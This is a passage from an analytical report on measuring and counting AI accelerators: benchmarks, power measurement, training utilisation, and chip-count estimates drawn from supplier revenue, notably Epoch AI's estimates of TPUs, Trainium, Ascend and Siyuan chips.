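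InferenceX runs open models with prompts and answers of fixed length, and it also has a test, AgentX, that imitates programming agents. SemiAnalysis recorded the structure of real agent sessions, including the length of each request, the pauses and the moments when one agent starts several others, and replays it with artificial text. The server must generate each answer at its full recorded length, and a valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. Each conversation starts with a unique marker so that the server cannot gain speed by reusing results stored from an earlier replay.

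SemiAnalysis publishes the script, software version and logs behind each result, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. That makes its results easier to check than a company's own summary. The records include power readings from the chip, and InferenceX reports joules per token and tokens per second per megawatt. SemiAnalysis's supporters include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia maintains the program that generates the requests for AgentX. The open code makes it harder for any of these companies to bias the test unnoticed.

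Artificial Analysis, another research firm, runs AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many programming agents a system can serve at once. The benchmark, described in the firm's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays real sessions of up to 200 turns, in which requests average about 27,000 tokens and some exceed 100,000. The firm keeps most of the test data private so that companies cannot tune for the exact questions, and it checks accuracy so that they cannot trade quality for speed.

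The results depend on the level of service required. For the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, the easiest level requires at least 20 tokens per second and a first token within 10 seconds. The hardest requires at least 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. 75% of requests must meet the speed target, and 95% must meet the time limit for the first token. The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the largest number the system can serve.

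AA-AgentPerf's main result is agents per megawatt, calculated from measured power instead of TDP. That power figure includes the GPU and its HBM but not host processors, networking or cooling, so a megawatt in this benchmark supports more agents than a megawatt delivered to a data centre. The first results, in June 2026, covered only Nvidia and AMD chips. Artificial Analysis has invited makers of other designs, including those that rely on SRAM, to take part.

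### The xPU-athalon study

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest set of measurements of the specialist firms' chips. This academic study, by a team from Harvard and Meta, compared five AI accelerators with three kinds of GPU. The team had to combine machines it could access directly with rented chips and online services.

The study ran Meta's Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights on the platforms that supported them. It also timed single operations such as matrix multiplication. The largest model could be run on Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq only through online services, which return answers but no hardware readings.

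For each platform, the table shows the team's access, the source of the power readings and the average power reported for the 8-billion-weight model. A power distribution unit (PDU) supplies electricity to the equipment in a rack and can record how much that equipment draws.

| Platform | Access | Source of power readings | Decode, share of TDP | Idle, share of TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | Eight-GPU servers | Built-in sensors | 45–60% | 20% |
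| AMD MI300X | Eight-GPU server | Built-in sensors | 80% | 20% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | One system | Nine PDUs, added together | 100% | 80% |
| SambaNova SN-40 | Online service; older SN-30 for power | PDUs in the rack | 75% | 40% |
| Intel Gaudi, first generation | Rented from Amazon | Built-in sensors | 45–60% | 30% |
| Groq | One rack of 72 chips; online service | Compiler output and a software tool | Not reported | Not reported |
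| Google TPU v5e | Rented from Google | None | None | None |

In prefill, all the platforms with power traces drew 75 to 100% of TDP. They differed much more in decode, where Nvidia's GPUs drew far less power while they waited for memory, but Cerebras drew as much as it had in prefill. Golden and colleagues report that idle power was 10 to 60% higher on Gaudi, SambaNova and Cerebras than on GPUs, but those figures are percentage points of TDP. Cerebras's idle power as a share of TDP is four times that of the GPUs.

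These results show that assuming the same load for all chips can cause large errors in energy estimates. Suppose a Cerebras system and an H100 each spend half their time on decode and half idle. The Cerebras system would average 90% of TDP and the H100 about 36%, taking the middle of Nvidia's decode range. An analyst who assumed 60% of TDP for both would underestimate the Cerebras system's energy use by a third and overestimate the H100's by about two-thirds.

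High idle power also makes efficiency depend on demand. Golden and colleagues calculate that a Cerebras system has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. An operator with a steady flow of requests could easily exceed that, but a laboratory using the machine a few hours a day would not.

The idle power figures are not directly comparable because they were measured differently. The Cerebras and SambaNova readings came from PDUs, which also record the power used by fans, power supplies and other equipment, while the GPU readings came from sensors that cover only the accelerator. Some of the extra idle power measured for Cerebras and SambaNova may therefore come from supporting equipment. However, Gaudi's idle figure came from its own sensor and is also higher than the GPUs'.

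The specialist chips were fast when serving a small number of users. On the 8-billion-weight model, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as an H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. The Groq and SambaNova times came from online services, so the team could not inspect the machines behind them.

Rankings changed with the workload. This result comes from a model of each platform's performance, because the team could not vary the batch size on the Cerebras and Groq machines. For the 70-billion-weight language model with 128,000 tokens of context, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use with few users. SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU v5e became competitive with larger batches. The number of users at which this happened depended on text length and language model size.

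Communication between chips also changed the ranking. A Groq chip has only 0.23 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and the number of accelerators needed for the 70-billion-weight model ranged from 2 to 576 across the platforms. Groq was among the best options for decode assuming data moved between its chips without delay, but not once the team allowed for realistic delays. In small tests that didn't require splitting work across chips, Groq multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100, though it drew up to 19 times as much power as other platforms.

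The study's energy figures need more caution than its timings because Golden and colleagues assumed constant power, multiplying the highest power they measured by the length of the run. A chip that drew 700 watts for 2 seconds and 400 watts for the next 8 would use 4,600 joules, but this method would give 7,000, or 52% too much. The team reduced the error by measuring prefill and decode separately, but power can also vary within each phase.

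Another problem affects the most striking energy result, that sending data across a Cerebras wafer takes 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s over the same distance. The published formula divides the extra power by the time, when it should multiply them. This may be only a printing error, but if the team calculated energy that way, the ratio would be wrong.

The choice of hardware limits what the results show about current chips. None of the five accelerators is a recent chip from Google, Amazon, Meta or Huawei. Amazon's cloud offered only the first generation of Gaudi, and the team measured power on SambaNova's SN-30 because it had no physical access to the SN-40. The specification comparison also mixes number formats, giving peak speed in an 8-bit format for the H100 and a 16-bit format for the TPU v5e.

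Such studies are rare because they are hard to carry out. By its own account, the team took about a year and a half to get a Llama model running on nine Groq racks, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would work. The researchers could get power data for Cerebras and SambaNova only with help from administrators who controlled the machines.

### Errors in power readings

Built-in sensors are convenient because software can read them during a test, but they can miss fast changes. Golden and colleagues could get a new reading every millisecond on some platforms but only every ten minutes on others. They repeated short operations in a loop so the slower meters had time to register them.

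Even a sensor that updates often may measure power for only part of each interval. Yang, Adamek and Armour studied Nvidia's built-in sensors in 2023 and found that those on the A100 and H100 sampled only a quarter of the running time. For example, a chip that draws 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and 300 watts for the next 75 averages 400 watts. A sensor that samples only 25 of those 100 milliseconds could report 700 or 300, depending on when it samples.

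Large training runs produce sudden changes in power draw. In slides on Ironwood, Google (2025) showed power swinging by megawatts within seconds or milliseconds as thousands of chips paused and restarted together. Google has added hardware and software features to smooth these swings.

Repeating a test many times, with varying pauses, averages out most of the timing error, but it does not correct a sensor that always reads 5% too high or too low. To correct the sensor, an engineer has to compare it with an accurate external meter. A cloud customer cannot connect one, and for the TPU v5e, Google's monitoring tool gives no power reading.

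Any comparison of a chip's built-in sensor with an external meter also needs to account for what each one measures. A wall meter includes losses in the power supply and the power used by everything else in the server, so it should read higher than the chip's sensor even if both are perfectly accurate. An analyst who treated the whole difference as sensor error would adjust an accurate reading and make it wrong.

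### How much of the peak training runs achieve

Developers do not often publish MFU, the utilisation measure needed to estimate training compute. Huawei reported an MFU of 30% in 2025 for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Meta reported 38 to 43% in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. Google reported 46% in 2022 for PaLM, trained on 6,144 of its custom TPU v4 chips.

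These figures do not show that Ascend is less efficient than the TPU. A mixture-of-experts model sends tokens between chips to reach different parts of the network, which adds communication but little arithmetic. Neither Llama 3.1 nor PaLM has that structure. The companies also chose which runs to report. An outsider relying only on this range could be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The MLPerf results give a more recent but only relative comparison. Ironwood's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about 93% of the GB300's, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 at 90% of the GB300's speed. If both systems used 8-bit numbers and needed the same amount of training, their utilisation was almost equal. But SemiAnalysis lists the GB300's 4-bit peak as 15,000 trillion operations per second. If the GB300 did most of its arithmetic at 4 bits, its utilisation was only about a third of Ironwood's.

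An analyst needs to know the number format before comparing utilisation. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that the June 2026 results named the format for the first time and that future rounds will require this. The analyst also needs to know the format behind developers' own figures, because a run at 40% of Ironwood's 16-bit peak is at 20% of its 8-bit peak.

Software accounts for part of the gap between peak and real speed. In June, 8,192 GB300s took 2.02 minutes to train DeepSeek-V3 to the target (Hardwareluxx prints the figure as seconds, but it fits the other results only as minutes). By November, the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, a 32% speedup. Hardwareluxx puts the gain on unchanged hardware across the November tests at about 20% for AMD and 20 to 85% for Nvidia. Google has also tuned common training workloads for Ironwood. Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues describe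 the gap between theoretical and real performance as the main challenge for Ironwood users in *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*.

Communication takes a larger share of the time as a system grows. The GB300 results in the table above rise about 50%, from 8,200 chip-minutes with 256 chips to 12,500 with 8,192 chips. Communication is probably not the only reason for the increase, because different operators ran the two systems and a larger system may need to process more data to reach the same quality. Google reports that Ironwood kept 96% of its efficiency up to 4,096 chips but gives no figure for the full 8,192.

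Memory limits also reduce utilisation. During training, a chip has to keep many intermediate results until it needs them again. If they do not fit in memory, the software can discard some and recalculate them later. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, but MFU does not count the repeated work. For PaLM, Google reported utilisation of 46% without the repeated operations and 58% with them. An estimate of total training compute needs to treat repeated operations the same way as the rule or target it is for.

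Failures hardly affect a two-minute benchmark, but they lower average utilisation over a training run that lasts weeks. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, though the system still did useful training more than 90% of the time. If MFU was 41% while the system was running and it ran for 90% of the period, average utilisation over the whole period was 37%. An outsider who knows the start and end dates but not the downtime needs the 37% figure to estimate the total computation.

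### Results from tuned systems

In MLPerf, the companies that make or rent out the hardware usually decide whether to enter and choose the software settings. Their engineers may spend months on a single test. This can make the results misleading for some questions.

The case for tuning is that a benchmark should show what the hardware can do, and an untuned result can be much too low. Golden and colleagues found that switching off common software optimisations made an H100 take up to 2.14 times as long per token, a larger difference than they measured between the H100 and SambaNova. Nvidia reports that one of its partners got up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second from the GB300 as in its first MLPerf results six months earlier.

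The case for using tuned benchmark results is particularly strong for custom accelerators that their designers use themselves. Google writes the TPU's software and also trains Gemini on the chip, so it may tune its own models at least as much as a benchmark entry. A tuned result is therefore closer to Google's real capability than a result from a customer who has just started renting the chip. A regulator that wants to know the most a cluster could do should also prefer the tuned result.

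Companies can tune their MLPerf submissions for the test instead of for useful work. SemiAnalysis complains that participants in other benchmarks often submit software built specifically for the benchmark, so the results do not reflect real performance. The reported speed may be higher than even an expert operator achieves on another model. MLPerf's peer review can catch broken rules, but it can miss settings that the rules allow and that help only with the benchmark model. The review also does not cover the ratios in press releases, as CoreWeave acknowledges in a footnote to its claim of a 2.7-fold speed-up.

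Uneven tuning is a bigger problem for comparisons than tuning itself. In AA-AgentPerf's first results, Nvidia supplied the settings for its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis created the settings for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 and MI355X may have more room for improvement. The "generational leap" it found from the H200 to Blackwell therefore partly reflects the difference between Nvidia's tuning and its own. The same problem would arise if an outside laboratory tested Trainium without Amazon's help and compared the result with Nvidia's best.

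Entry is voluntary, so companies can leave out tests on which they expect to do badly, and no review can remove that bias. But they also skip tests for other reasons, so a missing result is poor evidence that a chip is slow. In 2024 xpu.pub suggested that Intel had skipped a training round because too few customers bought its Gaudi chips for training to justify the work of tuning them. AMD submitted no result for the DeepSeek-R1 model in April 2026, then led that test in September with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's had 288.

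## Counting chips from financial records

Specifications, predictors and benchmarks describe a single chip or system, so to estimate a company's total computing power, an analyst also needs the number of chips. Most designers of custom accelerators don't disclose that number, but they pay other companies to make their chips, and some of those suppliers have to report their revenue to shareholders every quarter. An analyst can estimate the number of chips by dividing the money spent on them by the price of one chip.

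Epoch AI publishes estimates of this kind for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Its *Methodology* explains that the method differs by company because each discloses different information. The calculation is longest for Google's TPUs because Google reveals neither how many it buys nor what it pays.

### From Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Its partner Broadcom works out the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, so Google's spending on TPUs appears in Broadcom's revenue.

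Broadcom reports its total revenue from AI chips, but that includes networking chips as well as custom accelerators. Its executives have told analysts that accelerators account for about 65 to 70% of the total. In the 2025 financial year, Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion, so a 65% share gives about $13 billion for accelerators.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of that money came from Google. In 2024, Broadcom's only other large accelerator customer was Meta, which reported paying Broadcom about $987 million. Subtracting that payment from accelerator revenue left $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI drew on estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% that year. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, that spending would have reached $12 to 13 billion. Other analysts'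 estimates ranged from $11 to 13 billion.

The price of a TPU is also secret, so Epoch AI starts from a bill of materials, a list of the chip's parts and what each one costs. The cost of the processor depends on the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the chip and the share of chips that work. Epoch AI adds the cost of the HBM, the packaging that joins memory to processor, and smaller items such as the circuit board, power delivery and testing. For Ironwood, the total is $4,600 to $5,500. Memory is a large part of this, because HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte and Ironwood's 192 gigabytes would therefore cost roughly $1,900 to $3,800.

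Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, converts cost into price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 65%, based mainly on Broadcom's remarks on calls with analysts. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 the company said margins on custom chips were lower, and Tan later rejected a suggestion that they were only 45 to 50%. If an Ironwood chip costs $5,050 to make, it sells for $10,100 at a 50% margin and $14,400 at 65%. With $12 billion, Google could buy 1.19 million chips at the lower price or 0.83 million at the higher one.

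Outside estimates of TPU prices mostly agree with Epoch AI's. A semiconductor research firm put the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, compared with Epoch AI's medians of $6,000 and $4,100. But the same firm put Ironwood at $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's $12,000. The news site The Information also reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

Epoch AI also has to infer how Google divided its spending among TPU generations. It uses launch dates, press reports and conversations with experts, who say that production switches quickly from one generation to the next. Chips meant mainly for inference and those meant mainly for training have separate production lines, so one model of each can be made at the same time.

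Finally, Epoch AI assigns a range to every input and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for Huawei's uncertain specifications, to get a median and a 90% interval for each chip and quarter. For July to September 2025, it estimated 729,000 v6e chips (563,000 to 921,000) and 51,000 Ironwood chips (24,000 to 78,000). The intervals reflect only variation within the assumed ranges, so the simulation cannot correct for a true margin or mix that lies outside them.

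### Sensitivity to the mix of generations

The same money buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the TPU generation. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent it all on one kind of TPU at Epoch AI's median price.

| TPU | Production cost | Median price | Chips for $12 billion | 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | H100e for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
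| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 918 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 1,836 | 2.7 million |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 4,614 | 2.3 million |

For the same spending, the largest total in H100e is about three times the smallest. The number of chips is a poor guide to computing power here, because the same budget buys twice as many v5p chips as Ironwood chips but well under half the H100e.

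Epoch AI's data include both chip counts and H100e, so a reader can work out which peak figures it used. For example, it converted 405,292 v6e chips into 376,006 H100e, or 0.928 each, which is 1,836 divided by the H100's 1,979. The v6e figure is exactly twice Google's published BF16 peak, and the Ironwood figure matches Google's FP8 specification. For the v5p, Epoch AI used StorageReview's 918 instead of Google's FP8 peak of 459, perhaps because it also accepts ratings for 8-bit integers. With 459, $12 billion of v5p chips would provide only 0.46 million H100e.

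Google split its spending across generations, so the uncertainty is smaller than the table suggests. In Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, the v6e made up 87% of the TPUs shipped between January and early November 2025. If an analyst first assigned the whole $12 billion to the v6e and then moved a fifth of it to the v5p, the estimated number of chips would fall by 6% and the estimated computing power by 13%. Moving the same money to Ironwood instead would reduce the number of chips by 13% but the computing power by only 3%.

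A revision to the model showed the same effect with real estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), experts persuaded Epoch AI in January that Google had moved to new TPU generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. It changed the mix of generations in the model and slightly lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

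This problem is milder for Nvidia, which does not report H100 and H200 sales separately. The split does not affect H100e, but Epoch AI found that it meaningfully changes estimates of total memory, since the H200 has 76% more memory than the H100.

### Why the method is getting harder

Broadcom's revenue was a good proxy for Google's TPU purchases when Google was by far Broadcom's largest accelerator customer and bought TPUs only from Broadcom, but neither is true now.

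Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* reports that accelerators made up 73% of that revenue, or $12.2 billion. An analyst who still used a 65% share would estimate accelerator revenue at $10.9 billion, which is 11% too low.

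Broadcom now has six accelerator customers, and Anthropic has overtaken Google as the largest. Broadcom delivered Ironwood TPUs to both companies and began shipping OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. An analyst therefore has to subtract several undisclosed amounts from Broadcom's accelerator revenue to find what customers spent on TPUs. The analyst also can no longer assume that every TPU goes to Google.

Other suppliers have entered the TPU business. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom is shipping the TPU 8i for inference ahead of MediaTek's version, the 8t. As the 8t reaches volume production, an estimate based only on Broadcom's accounts will miss Google's main training chip. Google has also made a custom chip deal with Marvell.

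### Trainium, Ascend and Siyuan

Epoch AI cannot use the same calculation for Amazon, because Amazon's design partners earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs and no supplier's accounts show the spending separately. The best evidence is Amazon's own statement, in its results of 5 February 2026, that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

Even that statement is ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and executives said "over 1.4 million" on the accompanying call. The figure also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI treats it as the total for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

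Evidence on Amazon's other chips is much weaker. Epoch AI estimates that between 200,000 and 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were delivered in 2024. Each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2 by its specifications, so even a million of them would add only about 0.3 million Trainium2-equivalents to the 1.4 million. When Epoch AI last described its method, it left out Trainium3 for lack of information, although the chip had been generally available since December 2025.

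For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, close to the figures from SemiAnalysis, whose work it found more detailed.

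Those numbers give about 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers, converted at the same rates, give about 390,000, well below the interval. The interval therefore allows for error around the source Epoch AI trusted most, but not for the possibility that Bernstein was right. Epoch AI warns that its ranges for Huawei's chip counts are "relatively unprincipled" and that readers should not take them too literally.

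Cambricon discloses more, reporting in its annual report for 2025 that it sold 117,436 chips across all its products. To find the number of Siyuan 590s, Epoch AI subtracted the small chips that Cambricon sells for edge devices (equipment outside data centres). Edge revenue was 3.39 million yuan, and Epoch AI estimated a price of 471 yuan per chip from the previous year's figures. That gives about 7,200 edge chips, leaving roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s. The result does not depend much on the edge price. If the price were half the estimate, Cambricon would have sold twice as many edge chips, but the Siyuan total would fall by only 7%.

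The calculation for 2024 is less sound. Growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips that year and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI assumed that the 25,000 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 14,000 sold were edge chips. But the production figure covers every product, so the assumption holds only if Cambricon made almost no edge chips in 2024 and sold the 14,000 from stock. Other evidence still supports the estimate of 25,000 Siyuan 590s. Cambricon's top customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue. According to press reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which would be a similar share (80%) of the 25,000.

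The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The TPU row stops in early November because the January data end with Broadcom's financial year.

| Chips | Main evidence | Number in 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom's revenue and an estimated price | 2.35 million | 2.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's disclosure | 1.1 million | 0.7 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Other analysts' estimates | 800,000 | 530,000 |
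| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Cambricon's annual report | 110,000 | 29,000 |

The Siyuan's total computing power depends more on its disputed speed than on the number of chips. If each chip performs 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, as reported, the same 110,000 chips would equal about 39,000 H100e.

Epoch AI does not count several other custom accelerators, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia and the chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI believes that the chips it leaves out provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total. It says this estimate rests partly on limited research and partly on the assumption that it would have heard of any larger programme.

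### Trainium2: an estimate 1.8 times too high

Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips about a month before Amazon's disclosure. The estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and Epoch AI cut it to 1.4 million in March.

Epoch AI first estimated from satellite images and company statements that two large Amazon data centres serving Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips. To estimate Amazon's whole fleet, it had to guess what share was at those sites. It later modelled this share in two steps, assuming that the sites held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Multiplying the middle values puts 58% of the fleet at the two sites, which suggests a total of about 1.8 million chips. The full simulation gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

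If the estimate for the two sites was right and the total was 1.4 million, the two sites held 74% of the fleet, close to the maximum of 77% that the two ranges allow. Finding a million chips is good evidence that at least a million exist, but the estimate of the rest depended on two guesses, and an error in either would cause an error in the total.

Some evidence available at the time pointed to a lower number. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 that Epoch AI now estimates for 2024 gives about 1.4 million. The forecast was early and could easily have been wrong, but it was based on manufacturing capacity, so it did not have the weakness of the estimate based on data centres.

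Epoch AI gave no 90% interval for its original Trainium2 estimate, but wrote in its notes that it was "relatively confident" that shipments in 2024 and 2025 had exceeded 2 million. A reader who took 2 million as a safe minimum would have overestimated the fleet by more than 40%.

### Blackwell: an estimate 15% too low

The revenue method can be tested on Nvidia, because the company reports its revenue from AI computing and has disclosed some chip totals. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip generations using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. It calculated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025.

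Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. He counted the two processors in each package separately, so his figure meant 3 million chips as Epoch AI and most buyers count them. The estimate from financial records was only 15% below the 3 million, but it would have looked less than half the true number if compared with the 6 million.

Epoch AI's interval was also too narrow. Even the 95th percentiles for every quarter and both types of Blackwell chip add up to 2.97 million, which is below Nvidia's figure.

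Price is a likely cause. At the prices Epoch AI lists for the two types, its estimate represents about $99 billion of sales, or $39,000 per chip. Spread over 3 million chips, the same revenue gives $33,000 per chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the cheaper type. Nvidia may have sold more of its cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell and too much to the previous generation, Hopper. Either error would affect several quarters in the same direction, so adding more quarters would not cancel it out.

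Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with the 4 million that Huang disclosed. This is a weaker test, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to bring the estimate closer to Nvidia's figure. The combined estimate for Hopper and Blackwell was only 2% too low in number of chips. It was 7 to 8% too low in computing power, because it undercounted Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

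Nvidia published its figures before Epoch AI released its data, so unlike the Trainium2 case, this was not a prediction that a company later checked. Epoch AI noticed the disagreement but left it unresolved because it wanted a model that would also work for later quarters.

Google has never published a total that could test the TPU estimates in the same way. Nvidia's revenue is public and the press reports its prices widely, yet the true Blackwell figure was outside the interval. The TPU calculation needs more assumptions, including Google's share, the production cost and Broadcom's margin. Its published intervals are wider, but there is no evidence yet of how often they contain the true number.

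Data on chip components could provide a partial check on revenue-based estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset describes estimates of how much of the world's advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. If a revenue-based estimate required more high-bandwidth memory than Google could have bought, the assumed chip price or mix of chips would have to be wrong.

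### Current totals

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). That is 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than Ironwood's 2.33, which fits Broadcom's statement that it had begun shipping the newer TPU 8i. The quarter is probably Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, May to July, because the company had not published later results when the estimate came out on 4 November.

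The estimate is plausible given Broadcom's accounts. At $12,000 each, 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue of $12.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion for other customers' chips. This check is not independent, because Epoch AI's model starts from the same accounts.

The chips Epoch AI tracks totaled about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, half of it sold that year. The January table adds up to about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, after correcting Trainium2. Total 8-bit capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, reaching roughly 32 million H100e by mid-2026. This last estimate is approximate because the starting figure and the growth rate come from different editions of the data.

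There were also about 20 million physical chips at the end of 2025, so the average chip was about as powerful as an H100. This coincidence makes it easy to confuse the two units. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI for a total of about 20 million AI chips that doubles roughly every nine months and would reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's published growth rates are for computing power, so the 200 million may be H100e. If so, the number of physical chips will be lower, because new chips are several times as fast as an H100.

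The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's January data gave a rate of 3.3-fold per year, but that was an average since 2022 and included the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

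### Produced, delivered, operating, owned and used

Two accurate counts of the same chip can differ because they refer to different points in its life. A chip leaves the factory, reaches a customer and starts running in a data centre, sometimes months later. Its owner may then rent it to another company.

Cambricon produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so an analyst who used the production figure would overestimate that year's sales by 9%. Morgan Stanley's Trainium forecast counted chips late in manufacturing, some time before delivery. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but its sources do not always allow this.

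Delivered chips add no computing power until a data centre has space and electricity for them. Tan told analysts that Broadcom's latest forecast took account of whether data centre sites would be available, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips either, but that matters less because most of the world's computing power is new.

Analysts can no longer assume that Google owns all newly shipped TPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order for TPUs that Broadcom received in the previous quarter. Adding those chips to Google's total would overstate how much computing power Google controls, and adding them to both companies' totals would count them twice.

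Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. But ownership estimates don't show who uses the chips or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, while Google and Meta use some of theirs for cloud customers, search, advertising and other services.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. Epoch AI started from a developer's power capacity if the developer had disclosed it. Otherwise, it relied on financial accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres.

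| Developer | Computing power used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 30% of all the computing power sold by then. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of their business. Google DeepMind could have had more computing power than OpenAI, or only slightly more than half as much.

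A company's AI laboratory may use only part of the computing power the company owns. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.1 million H100e of TPUs at Google by early November 2025, about twice what Google DeepMind used. Google also owns many Nvidia GPUs. A regulator who assumed that Google DeepMind could use every TPU would credit it with at least double its likely computing power, though Google could presumably give it more chips for an important project.

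Even the amount of computing power a developer uses is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve its products and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its released models.

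## Inferring compute from data centres and electricity

Financial records can show how many chips a company bought, but rarely where it put them. Chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power capacity from the equipment that delivers electricity and removes heat. The analyst can then divide that capacity by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. This works even when the owner publishes no accounts, but the analyst still has to find out or guess which chips are inside, because power capacity alone doesn't identify them.

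### From buildings to megawatts

Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. It began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

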